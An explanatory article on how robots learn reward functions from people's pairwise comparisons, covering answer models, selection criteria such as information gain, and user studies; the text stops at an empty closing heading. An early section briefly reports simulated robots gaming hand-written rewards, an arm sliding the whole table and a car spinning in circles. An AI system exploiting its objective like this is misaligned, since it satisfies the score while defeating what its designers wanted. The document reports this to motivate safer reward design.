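# How robots learn what people want by asking them to compare movements, and how much control this gives the user

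## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot how a person wants a task done. The robot shows the person two possible movements, the person picks the better one, and the robot uses the answer to revise its estimate of what the person cares about. This estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives every movement a score. After the questions, the robot performs the movement that scores highest. In the active version of the method, the robot also computes which two movements to show next, so that it learns as much as possible from each answer. Researchers have tried this on machines including simulated cars, robot arms and leg exoskeletons.

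### Why ask for comparisons at all

If a designer writes the reward function by hand, the robot will maximise it in any way the designer forgot to rule out. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes two simulated cases. An arm rewarded for sliding a block along a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road.

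Experts have this problem too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed expert practitioners and found that they typically judged how good each action was in each situation. A learning algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole run, so rewards that look sensible for each step can together favour the wrong behaviour. For example, small bonuses for every moment near the goal can add up to more than the bonus for arriving. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned a reward by hand for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to touch down on a pad. Their final weights varied widely, especially those for distance, tilt, crashing and landing safely. This variation is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because quite different weights can produce the same landing.

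Another way to teach a robot is to show it what to do, which works well for simple tasks. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach an arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, by joystick and by hand gestures, then replayed the 168 recorded demonstrations. Picking up a peg and dropping it in a bowl succeeded in 88 to 99% of replays, depending on the teaching method. Touching a measuring point with a probe succeeded in 72 to 83%, and wrapping a cable around a fixture in only 49 to 58%. Most failures were handling errors, such as a bad grasp or a misaligned probe, and few came from teachers misunderstanding the goal.

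Guiding the arm by hand was the easiest of the three methods, but it is tiring, and the teacher has to pay attention to the position of the whole arm, not just the gripper. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), 12 students needed less practice to move a seven-jointed arm by hand than to steer it with a controller, but they didn't want to collect large amounts of data by hand. Neither study had a robot infer its teacher's preferences. Vanc and colleagues replayed the recorded movements, and Li and colleagues trained a robot to imitate one practised person's demonstrations. But a robot that infers a reward function from clumsy demonstrations will tend to treat some of the clumsiness as intended.

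Skilled demonstrations can mislead a robot too. Basu and colleagues found in 2017 that people want their autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do, so a car that learned from its owner's driving would drive more aggressively than the owner wants.

To compare movements, a person only has to watch and judge. Palan and colleagues tested how much this helps with 15 people and a Fetch robot, whose arm had to reach a goal while staying low and clear of an obstacle. Each participant trained the robot once with five demonstrations, steering it from a keyboard, which many found hard, and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the robot they had trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred to train a robot that way (p = 0.02 on both questions). But they did not rate this method as easier, and several complained that each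 new question took about 45 seconds to appear.

### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is one complete movement of the robot, from start to finish. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, define it as the sequence of states the robot passes through and the actions it takes, and their set-up is typical of the field. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory. For the Fetch arm, Palan and colleagues used the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to the obstacle. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much the feature counts and in which direction. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

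R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ stands for a trajectory, φ(ξ) for its features and w for the vector of weights. Multiplying every weight by ten would change the scores but not the rankings, so Bıyık and colleagues cap the length of w at 1.

The designer picks the features in advance and the robot learns only their weights, so a modest number of answers is enough. But if a user prefers a trajectory because it is smoother, and smoothness isn't among the features, the robot has to attribute the choice to something else, such as height. Richer reward functions, including neural networks, are possible in principle, but *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) mostly uses simple ones because it is hard to maintain a probability distribution over a very large number of parameters.

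For example, a robot arm might carry a mug across a table where someone is sitting. Feature 1 is how low the arm carries the mug, from 0 (as high as it can reach) to 1 (just above the table). Feature 2 is the distance from the person, from 0 (touching) to 1 (the far edge of the table). The user has one of four weight vectors, and the robot assigns each the same probability. The table lists the kind of trajectory that scores well under each vector, along with the scores for trajectories A and B. Trajectory A is low and fairly close to the person, with features (0.8, 0.3). Trajectory B is high and farther away, with features (0.2, 0.6).

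| Weights | Trajectory the user wants | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | As low as possible, however close to the person | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Low and far away, with distance counting somewhat more | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | As far away as possible, at any height | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | Far away and high up | −0.24 | 0.36 |

The minus sign in the last row means that this user dislikes low carrying, perhaps because the table is full of glasses. The user in the second row cares more about distance than about height but still prefers A, because A is better by 0.6 on height and worse by only 0.3 on distance. A person's choice depends on the weights and on how far apart the two options are on each feature.

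Suppose the robot had to choose between A and B before asking anything. Averaged over the four possible users, A scores 0.395 and B scores 0.44. Because the reward is linear, the robot can get the same scores by averaging the users' weights to (0.25, 0.65) and scoring each trajectory once with that average. It would choose B, which is the worse trajectory for a user with either of the first two weight vectors, so it needs to find out which user it has.

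### The belief, and how an answer changes it

The robot records what it has learned as a belief, a probability distribution over the weights the user might have. In the mug example, the belief starts as four probabilities of one quarter each. In a real system, the weights can take any value within the length limit, and the belief usually starts as a uniform distribution over all of them.

A query is the set of trajectories that the robot shows the user, usually two. The whole procedure is a loop:

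1. The robot chooses a query, using its current belief.
2. The user watches the trajectories and picks one.
3. The robot updates its belief in light of the answer.
4. After enough rounds, the robot stops asking and performs the trajectory with the highest expected reward under its belief.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Write Q for the query, q for the trajectory the user picked and b for the belief:

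new b(w) ∝ P(q | Q, w) × old b(w)

To update the probability of a weight vector, the robot multiplies its old probability by the probability that a user with those weights would have given this answer. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability toward weights that make the answer more likely. The term P(q | Q, w) is the answer model, an assumption about how people with given preferences choose.

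Bıyık and colleagues also assume that each answer depends only on the current query and the user's weights, not on earlier questions. The final belief is then the starting belief multiplied by the likelihood of each answer, in any order. This is convenient, but if a user works out halfway through what they actually want, the early answers still count as much as the late ones.

### One bit per answer

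A comparison between two trajectories has two possible answers, so a robot can learn at most one bit from it, which is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. It learns a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the user's weights fully determine the answer. The overview of APReL, a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of a car at an intersection, where a user who compares speeding up with slowing down supplies at most one bit. A demonstration contains much more information because it includes an action for every moment of the movement.

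Four equally likely weight vectors amount to two bits of uncertainty, so the robot in the mug example needs at least two comparisons to be sure which user it has. Comparing A with B would be a good start, because users with the first two vectors prefer A and users with the last two prefer B, so an error-free answer rules out half the possibilities. Comparing A with a trajectory C that has features (0.7, 0), which is slightly higher than A and brushes against the person, would be uninformative. All four users prefer A to C, so the answer would not change the robot's belief.

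Learning more features takes more questions. Ten perfect answers can shrink the set of plausible weights to about a thousandth of its original volume, but with ten weights to learn, that only halves the range of each one. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, a robot without a demonstration needed 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with the simulated Fetch arm to match the accuracy it reached with one demonstration and 10 questions. The demonstrations came from a planning program that had the true weights, so a person's would probably save fewer questions. Answering 20 or 30 questions takes a lot of someone's time for three or four features, and a robot that chooses its pairs poorly will need more. Most of the technical work in the field therefore goes into the selection criterion, the quantity a robot maximises when it chooses the next question.

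### Where the method came from

At the start of the 2010s, researchers brought learning from rankings into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with swarm robotics in mind, where the designer wants a certain behaviour from the whole swarm. This makes it hard to specify what each robot should be rewarded for, and just as hard to demonstrate the behaviour, but an expert can still judge which of two attempts was better.

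In APRIL, the program performs a new behaviour, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the program updates a linear score over trajectories and picks its next attempt. Akrour and colleagues had proposed this loop a year earlier. APRIL added active selection, in which the program picks the attempt it expects to lead to the best outcome once the expert has judged it, allowing for either answer. On two standard test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a simulated cancer patient, APRIL took about 15 comparisons to match a method that learned from an expert's demonstration. The expert in both tests was a few lines of code that always ranked attempts by the same rule, so the result shows how little information the algorithm needs, but not how well people supply it. Akrour and colleagues wanted good behaviour and treated an accurate score as only a means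 to it.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied the approach to robots that move continuously among other moving agents, and used it to learn the reward function itself. They argued that people often can't demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or rate it numerically, but can say which of two they prefer. Their system represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over a continuous range of reward functions. For each question, it computes two new trajectories that the vehicle could physically follow, chosen so that the answer will rule out as much of that range as possible. In a driving simulation, this method converged on the desired reward faster than asking questions without active selection or picking them from existing trajectories. They also ran a user study.

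Much of that set-up is still in use. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) also fit the weights of a linear reward by asking for preferences, though they track the region of weights consistent with the answers and narrow it with each question. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot still shows two trajectories and learns a set of reward weights from the person's choice. The paper still describes comparisons as a "low-effort channel" for finding out what a person wants.

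## What the robot assumes an answer means

A user who picks trajectory A over trajectory B may have chosen by mistake. If the robot treated every answer as correct, one mistake would permanently rule out the user's true weights. Robots therefore use an answer model that allows for mistakes, and most use the same one.

### From rewards to probabilities

The standard answer model carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a user with weights w picks A:

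P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ))

Here ψ is the features of A minus the features of B, so w·ψ is how much more reward A has than B for this user. The number β, which Bıyık calls the rationality coefficient, measures how consistent the user is. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows they pick the higher-reward trajectory more reliably. If a query has more than two trajectories, the probability that the user picks each one is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward, a rule known as softmax.

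In the mug example, ψ is (0.6, −0.3), because A is lower than B but closer to the person. Suppose β is 5. A user with weights (1, 0), who cares only about carrying the mug low, gets 0.6 more reward from A and picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or about 95%. A user with weights (0.6, 0.8) gets only 0.12 more from A and picks it about 65% of the time. The users with weights (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) prefer B but still pick A about 18% and 5% of the time, respectively.

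If the user picks A, Bayes' rule moves the four probabilities from 25% each to 52%, 35%, 10% and 3%. The designer controls how much a single answer counts by choosing β. With β = 1, the same answer would raise the first weight vector only from 25% to 33%. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) leaves β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. The length of the weight vector can then have the same effect as β, because a shorter vector makes every choice closer to a coin flip.

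Under the formula, most mistakes happen when the user finds two movements almost equally good. A user who sometimes hits the wrong key also makes mistakes on obvious pairs, and these do more damage because no plausible weights make those answers likely. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) simulated such a user with a program that compared clips of a robot arm pressing a button and gave some wrong answers at random. A robot trained with an existing method pressed the button in 16% of attempts when 10% of the answers were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in every attempt. The paper's own method starts from a rough hand-written reward and learns a correction to it. With this method, the robot succeeded in 99% of attempts at the lower error rate and 46% at the higher one. All of these methods trained neural networks,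 so the results may not apply to a reward with three or four weights.

### When the two options look the same

A robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Hardly anyone could tell these apart, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, and a user who has to choose will guess. They therefore add an "About Equal" option to the answer model. Write d for β w·ψ, and δ for the smallest difference that the user notices, on the same scale:

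P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The three probabilities add up to 1. If δ is 0, the probability of "about equal" is zero and the other two match the standard model. With β = 5 and δ = 1, the user with weights (1, 0) picks A 88% of the time, B 2% of the time and "about equal" 10% of the time. The user with weights (0.6, 0.8) picks A 40% of the time, B 17% and "about equal" 43%.

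This makes "about equal" a useful answer. If all four probabilities start at 25%, the answer raises (0.6, 0.8) to 46% and (0, 1) to 32%, and lowers the other two to 11% each. The robot learns that the user probably sees a trade-off between A and B, or at least has no strong feelings about them.

People may press the same button for "about equal" and "I don't know", but the two answers mean different things. The formula describes the preference of a user who finds two trajectories equally good. A user who can't work out which is better may have strong feelings that they haven't yet managed to apply to the choice. If the robot treats their answer as "about equal", it will wrongly infer that the rewards are close.

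### Do people answer this way?

Because w·ψ adds up all the features, the model assumes that the user has considered all of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* argues that people can't do this because working memory is limited. If the user with weights (0.6, 0.8) notices only the distance from the person and not the height, they pick B. With β = 5, the robot then gives a probability of 44% to (−0.6, 0.8), the user who wants the mug carried high, and only 16% to the correct weights. In the paper's user study, telling people which features to look at significantly improved the learned reward, so they had probably been overlooking some. Some newer answer models account for attention to single features.

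The model also assumes that the preference exists before the robot asks. In one of Bıyık's experiments, people compared a simulated robot's throws of a ball toward a near basket and a far one. Some users weren't sure how to judge a throw that landed between the baskets, and the robot ended up much less certain of their weights. Others ranked a long miss above a hit in the near basket, because the miss was at least an attempt at the far one. They may well have decided this only when they saw such a throw.

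If people simply looked up a preference they already had, the display shouldn't affect their answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) tested this with 31 people and a simulated wheeled robot that drove past a standing person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs of trajectories three times: in a virtual-reality headset, in a flat video from the standing person's viewpoint and in a flat video from above. Participants could not choose a tie, and they gave 2,325 answers in total. Between any two displays, they gave the same answer 67 to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

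Much of this apparently large effect of the display could be ordinary inconsistency. Nobody judged a pair twice on the same display, so there is no baseline for how often people change their answers anyway. A user who picks their favourite 80% of the time, whatever the display, would match their own earlier answers 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

However, the changes also followed a pattern that random slips would not produce. When participants changed their minds between the headset and a flat screen, they tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths on the flat screen, sometimes closer to the person. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because they hadn't controlled how the two trajectories in each pair differed. They then trained a robot on the answers from each display. The robot trained on headset answers came no closer than 1.33 metres to the person on average,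 compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on answers from the view from above. Without any preference training, the figure was 1.25 metres, so the headset answers moved the robot farther from the person, while those from the view from above moved it closer. Because the researchers trained only one robot per display, chance may account for some of the gap.

Participants were more confident in their judgements in virtual reality, and 81% ranked it the most useful of the three. Virtual reality probably gives a better sense of how close a robot feels, but the study used no physical robot, so it can't show which answers match what people would want in a real room.

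The robot also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. Bıyık describes a variant for users whose preferences shift with what the robot has just done. After the user chooses a trajectory, the robot asks about new ones that begin where the chosen one ended, and so learns how the preferences change. A robot using the standard model would attribute such a shift to inconsistency.

Users may also choose an answer to teach the robot something. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, cites experiments by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool on people who believed that their answers would train an AI system. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's judgements.) People who believe this often change their answers, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach the system a norm. A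 robot's user might likewise pick B to teach the arm to stay farther from the person, even though they like A slightly better. The robot would misread this answer in the same way as an overlooked feature, because one answer shifts the weights on height and distance together.

### Is it the total reward that people judge?

The answer model assumes that people compare the total reward of what they see. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare clips of a simulated arm opening a window. Each clip's total reward was displayed above it as a guide for unclear cases. For some kinds of pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper gives no figure for how often this happened.

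This finding does not necessarily mean that the answer model is wrong. The "true" reward came with the simulation and measures only how close the gripper is to the handle and how far the window has opened. The volunteers may have been maximising a reward of their own that includes graceful movement. If so, the formula is right but the list of features is incomplete.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran a cleaner test, because they taught participants the reward function first. The task was a delivery game on a grid, where a van loses a point for each ordinary move, gains a point for a coin, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. A van that collects a coin while driving away from its destination loses two points in three moves, and a van that drives straight toward the destination loses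 three. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second van is clearly doing a better job.

An alternative rule is that people prefer the clip with the smaller shortfall, which is how much reward the van's moves give up compared with the best possible moves. The paper calls this regret. Among participants who received no special instructions, the total-reward rule predicted 49 to 55% of answers in the delivery game, which is close to chance, while the shortfall rule predicted 56 to 70%.

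The two rules agree when both trajectories start in the same place and run to the end of the task, as long as each action has a predictable result. The problem is therefore unlikely to affect a user who watches the arm carry the mug all the way across the table. The problem matters when people judge fragments, as they often do in systems that learn neural-network rewards. Cao's volunteers, for example, saw 50-step clips from 500-step attempts.

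### Training people to fit the model

Researchers usually respond to such mismatches by looking for a better model of how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried instead to change how people answer, in a paper whose current version is dated April 2026. They showed each clip's total reward or shortfall beside it, trained people to calculate either, or reworded the question. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the intended rule, with and without each change.

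| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Fit without the change | Fit with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number shown beside each clip | Total reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number shown beside each clip | Shortfall | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training in the same game | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
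| Training, then a different game | Total reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Shortfall | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Total reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Shortfall | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked well, even though nobody told participants to use them. A real robot can't display them, because it would need to know the reward function it is trying to learn. Training people instead worked about as well in the same game. When people moved to a new game set in space, only the total-reward training carried over. Those who had learned the shortfall rule found it harder to stay focused, and the researchers blame fatigue.

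The question "Which path do you prefer?" was reworded as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the wording about outcomes had a significant effect. In another experiment, where tunnels sent the van to random places, neither of two rewordings had a significant effect on how well answers fitted the intended rules.

The p-values (below 0.01 for the successful training) make the evidence for training and rewording look stronger than it is, because the tests treat every answer as a separate data point, though only nine or ten people supplied the answers in each group. The researchers also excluded and replaced 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment, because they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, but a robot has to learn from its owner even if the owner misunderstands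 it.

A better fit usually led to a better learned reward, but not always. People trained on total reward followed the rule well, but the computer still often learned a reward that produced poor driving. Adding the same bonus to every move raises the scores of two three-move clips equally, so comparing them can't reveal the bonus. The bonus strongly affects behaviour, though, because a van that earns points for each move can score more by never arriving. Performance improved once the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early.

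### Who benefits from the training?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend training people to suit the algorithm, saying it leaves a person's reward function alone and changes only how the person expresses it. They argue that no answer model will ever fit everyone, because people differ and are subject to influences that are hard to model. Even a perfect model of how people choose might be too slow to compute with or need too many answers. If people know how the computer interprets their answers, it can learn more about what they care about.

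This is a good argument, because a user who knows how the robot will interpret an answer is better placed to get what they want from it. But the experiments can't show that training leaves people's own preferences intact, because the researchers gave participants a reward function to work with. That is also why the trainers could mark practice answers as right or wrong. They couldn't do the same for someone's taste in how a robot should carry a mug, though they could still teach the rule on a game and let the person apply it at home.

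The total-reward rule also seems to have gone against people's judgement. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on total reward gave an average of 4.2, and people trained on shortfall gave 6.3. Training on total reward still gave people a rule that settled nearly every pair, whether or not they agreed with it. They answered "can't tell" on 3 pairs, while untrained participants did so on 27 of 500.

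For short clips, it therefore seems better to design the robot to assume the shortfall rule, which people already tend to follow, and to use training only where their answers depart from it. This makes the designer's work harder than the total-reward model would, because to calculate a shortfall the computer has to estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers.

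## How the robot chooses which pair to show

The robot scores each candidate pair by how useful the answer should be and shows the pair with the highest score. It looks only one question ahead because planning the whole series in advance, though ideal, is hard to compute. A full plan would have to include what to ask after each possible answer, and ten questions with two answers each can be answered in 1,024 ways. Bıyık and colleagues point out that finding the best plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

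The robot uses a selection criterion to score the possible pairs. Three common criteria are volume removal, information gain and maximum regret. The choice of criterion can change which pair scores best, and it affects how hard the questions are and which of the user's preferences the robot learns about.

### Two questions about the mug

The mug example shows how the criteria differ. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both features run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and let β be 1. The four weight vectors again start at 25% each. The robot is considering two queries:

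- The height query compares the lowest possible trajectory with the highest, at the same distance from the person. The difference in features, ψ, is (2, 0).
- The trade-off query compares a trajectory that is as low and as close to the person as possible with one that is as high and as far away as possible. Here ψ is (2, −2).

For a user with weights (0.6, 0.8), the low trajectory in the trade-off query has 0.4 less reward than the high one (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4), so the answer model gives a 40% chance that they pick the low one. The table lists this chance for every user. The last column is for a pointless query in which the robot shows the same trajectory twice.

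| User's weights | Height query | Trade-off query | Same trajectory twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 77% | 40% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 23% | 6% | 50% |
| Average (the robot's prediction) | 60% | 36% | 50% |

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal in their 2017 system. In the first half of Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its old probabilities by the answer model's probabilities for the user's answer. Before rescaling, the results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If the user picks the low trajectory in the height query, the results add up to 0.25 × (0.88 + 0.77 + 0.50 + 0.23) = 0.60, so the volume removed is 0.40.

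The sum is always equal to p(q), the probability that the robot gave to answer q before hearing it. So:

volume removed by answer q = 1 − p(q)

With continuous weights, the robot can't add up all the possibilities. Instead it draws M samples from its belief, w₁ to w_M, and averages over them:

p(q) ≈ (1/M) × [P(q | Q, w₁) + … + P(q | Q, w_M)]

The robot has to score a pair before the user answers. It can use the worse case, which is the answer that removes less volume, or the average volume removed over both answers, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of p(q). For two trajectories, both scores rank pairs in the same order because both depend only on how close p(q) is to one half. In the worse case, the height query removes 0.40 of the volume and the trade-off query removes 0.36.

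The volume removed would be a sensible criterion if users never made mistakes. Each answer would either keep a weight vector or rule it out, and the volume removed would be the share of the belief ruled out. The best question would split the belief in half.

But when users sometimes choose wrongly, an answer removes some of the volume equally from all the weight vectors, and rescaling restores it. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, every user picks each copy half the time. All four probabilities fall from 25% to 12.5%, so the volume removed is 0.50, the highest possible score for two options. Rescaling then returns them to 25%, so the robot has learned nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that showing identical trajectories is always an optimal query under volume removal.

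Pairs that are nearly identical have the same problem. They score well because the robot can't predict the user's answer, but that is only because the user can't tell the options apart. A robot could therefore end up asking the user to compare 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The problem gets worse if the robot picks several questions at once by taking the highest scores. Bıyık notes that these questions would all cluster around pairs with almost no difference in features.

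Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to how robots search for a pair. The search usually stops at a local optimum, a pair that scores better than slight variations on it, without finding the pair with the highest score overall. Many of these local optima are more informative than the highest-scoring pair.

Sadigh and colleagues also proved a bound on how many questions their method needs. But the bound applies to volume before rescaling, so it gives little information about how well the robot learns, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged in 2020.

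### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the weights, with the remaining uncertainty measured after rescaling. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability. In the mug example, entropy starts at 2 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues derive a formula that a robot can compute:

1. The fall in entropy is the average of log₂ of the new probability of the weights divided by the old one.
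2. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is P(q | Q, w) / p(q), because p(q) is the number that the robot divides by when it rescales.
3. The robot doesn't know the weights or the answer yet, so it averages over both, using M samples from the belief for the weights.

This gives:

information gain ≈ (1/M) × Σ_w Σ_q P(q | Q, w) × log₂[P(q | Q, w) / p(q)]

The sums run over the M sampled weight vectors and the possible answers. If the probability of each answer is the same for every user, as with two identical trajectories, then P(q | Q, w) equals p(q), so the logarithm and the information gain are both zero. The information gain takes about as much work to compute as the volume removed.

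Splitting the logarithm into two parts shows what makes a question good:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty, averaged over the belief

Both uncertainties are measured in bits. The uncertainty is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely, and about 0.53 bits when one of them has an 88% chance. A good question is therefore one that the user can answer with confidence but whose answer the robot can't predict. Volume removal accounts only for the robot's uncertainty.

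| | Height query | Trade-off query | Same trajectory twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removed in the worse case | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| User's own uncertainty, on average (bits) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The two criteria rank the three queries in opposite orders. The robot can predict the answers to the height and trade-off queries about equally badly, but users would answer the trade-off query more decisively. The user with weights (0, 1) doesn't care about height, so they pick at random in the height query but choose the high, distant trajectory 88% of the time in the trade-off query. If a user picks the low trajectory, the probability that their weights are (1, 0) rises from 25% to 60% after the trade-off query, but only to 37% after the height query.

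These calculations depend on the answer model, in which a question is easy if the two rewards are far apart, however many things the user has to weigh up. The trade-off query is therefore easier under this model, but a real person might find it easier to compare two heights than to weigh height against distance.

Planning only one question ahead can also be short-sighted. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that asking the most informative question each time was guaranteed to come close to the best possible series of questions. They dropped this claim in their 2020 paper. The proof would require later questions to have diminishing returns whatever the user answers. They do on average, but a surprising answer can leave the robot less certain than before, and the next question may then teach it more.

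### Are the questions easier for people?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria in four simulated tasks: an abstract mathematical system, a car in traffic, a robot that throws an object at baskets, and a Fetch arm that reaches past obstacles. They simulated 100 users, each with a random weight vector, who answered according to the standard answer model. The robot chose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories made from random actions and represented its belief with 100 samples.

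The learned weights approached the true ones faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks. Simulated users also made fewer mistakes, averaging 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run, depending on the task, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 for volume removal. Random questions led to only slightly more mistakes than information gain, so most of the extra mistakes with volume removal come from its unusually hard questions.

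Giving users an "About Equal" option helped both methods. Identical trajectories were no longer the best query under volume removal, because the robot could now predict that users would call them equal. Wrong answers fell to 1.1–1.7 per run with information gain and 2.0–2.8 with volume removal. The robot still learned faster with information gain, and it also did in three tasks where it designed its own trajectories instead of choosing from the 500,000 pairs.

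In the user study, 15 people answered questions about the simulated car and the throwing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch arm. They first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each person then answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

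Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, although this difference was significant only for the car and the throwing robot. In these two tasks, the researchers then showed each participant the best trajectory according to the weights each method had learned. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory from information gain (p < 0.05).

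This is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal for real users. It is weaker evidence that the robot needs to choose its questions so carefully, because the user study didn't include random questions. People also ranked the features before they saw any trajectories, which may have made every question easier by getting them to think about what mattered to them.

### What an informative pair looks like

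With a linear reward, the two parts of information gain have a simple geometric meaning. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, work it out for a robot whose current estimate of the weights is ŵ. The robot is least able to predict the answer when the probability of each choice is one half:

1 / (1 + exp(−ŵ·ψ)) = 1/2, so ŵ·ψ = 0

The robot looks for two trajectories that have the same reward under its current estimate, ŵ, but very different features. Their rewards are equal when ψ, the difference between their features, is perpendicular to ŵ. The robot favours very different features because the user is least uncertain about which trajectory they prefer when w·ψ is far from zero.

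The robot sometimes has to compromise between showing a pair that is evenly matched and showing one whose trajectories are far apart. At the start of the mug example, the average weights are (0.25, 0.65). A pair with ψ = (2, −0.77) is almost an exact tie under these weights, but the robot gains only 0.26 bits from it. It gains 0.36 bits from the trade-off query because the two trajectories are farther apart, even though it expects the user to prefer the high one.

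Because of this geometry, a robot that has nearly finished learning shows the user two mediocre trajectories. Suppose the robot is almost sure that the user's weights are (0.6, 0.8), and the arm can produce any trajectory whose features lie within a circle of radius 1. The user's favourite trajectory has features (0.6, 0.8) and a reward of 1, while the worst has a reward of −1. The robot shows the two trajectories that have equal rewards but lie as far apart as possible. These are at opposite ends of a diameter, at (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6), and both have a reward of 0. One carries the mug low but close to the person, and the other carries it far away but high up. The user may well conclude from these options that the robot isn't learning, even though it could already do much better than either.

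The questions also get harder to answer. Once all the plausible weights are close to ŵ, two trajectories that score equally under ŵ also score almost equally under the user's own preferences, so the user's answer is close to random.

Dennler and colleagues ran simulations in which 100 users each ranked four trajectories at a time for 30 rounds. With information gain, the trajectories shown had an average reward of 0.00, whether there were 4, 8, 16 or 32 features. This average covers the whole run, so users saw poor options throughout.

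The paper's own method, CMA-ES-IG, samples trajectories around a centre that moves toward the ones the user has ranked highly. It then groups the samples into clusters and shows the middle of each, so that the options are good but still look different. The table compares its accuracy with that of information gain, using the average alignment over the run. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. CMA-ES-IG's averages were between 0.53 and 0.82.

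| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

With many features, showing better options doesn't reduce accuracy. But robots that learn from comparisons typically use three or four features, and with so few, they learn the weights somewhat better when they choose pairs by information gain. Information gain also did better in four further simulations with four features each, which included driving and designing a robot's face, though usually by only one or two hundredths. A designer might well accept slightly less accurate weights in order to show users trajectories they like.

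### Learning the behaviour instead of the weights

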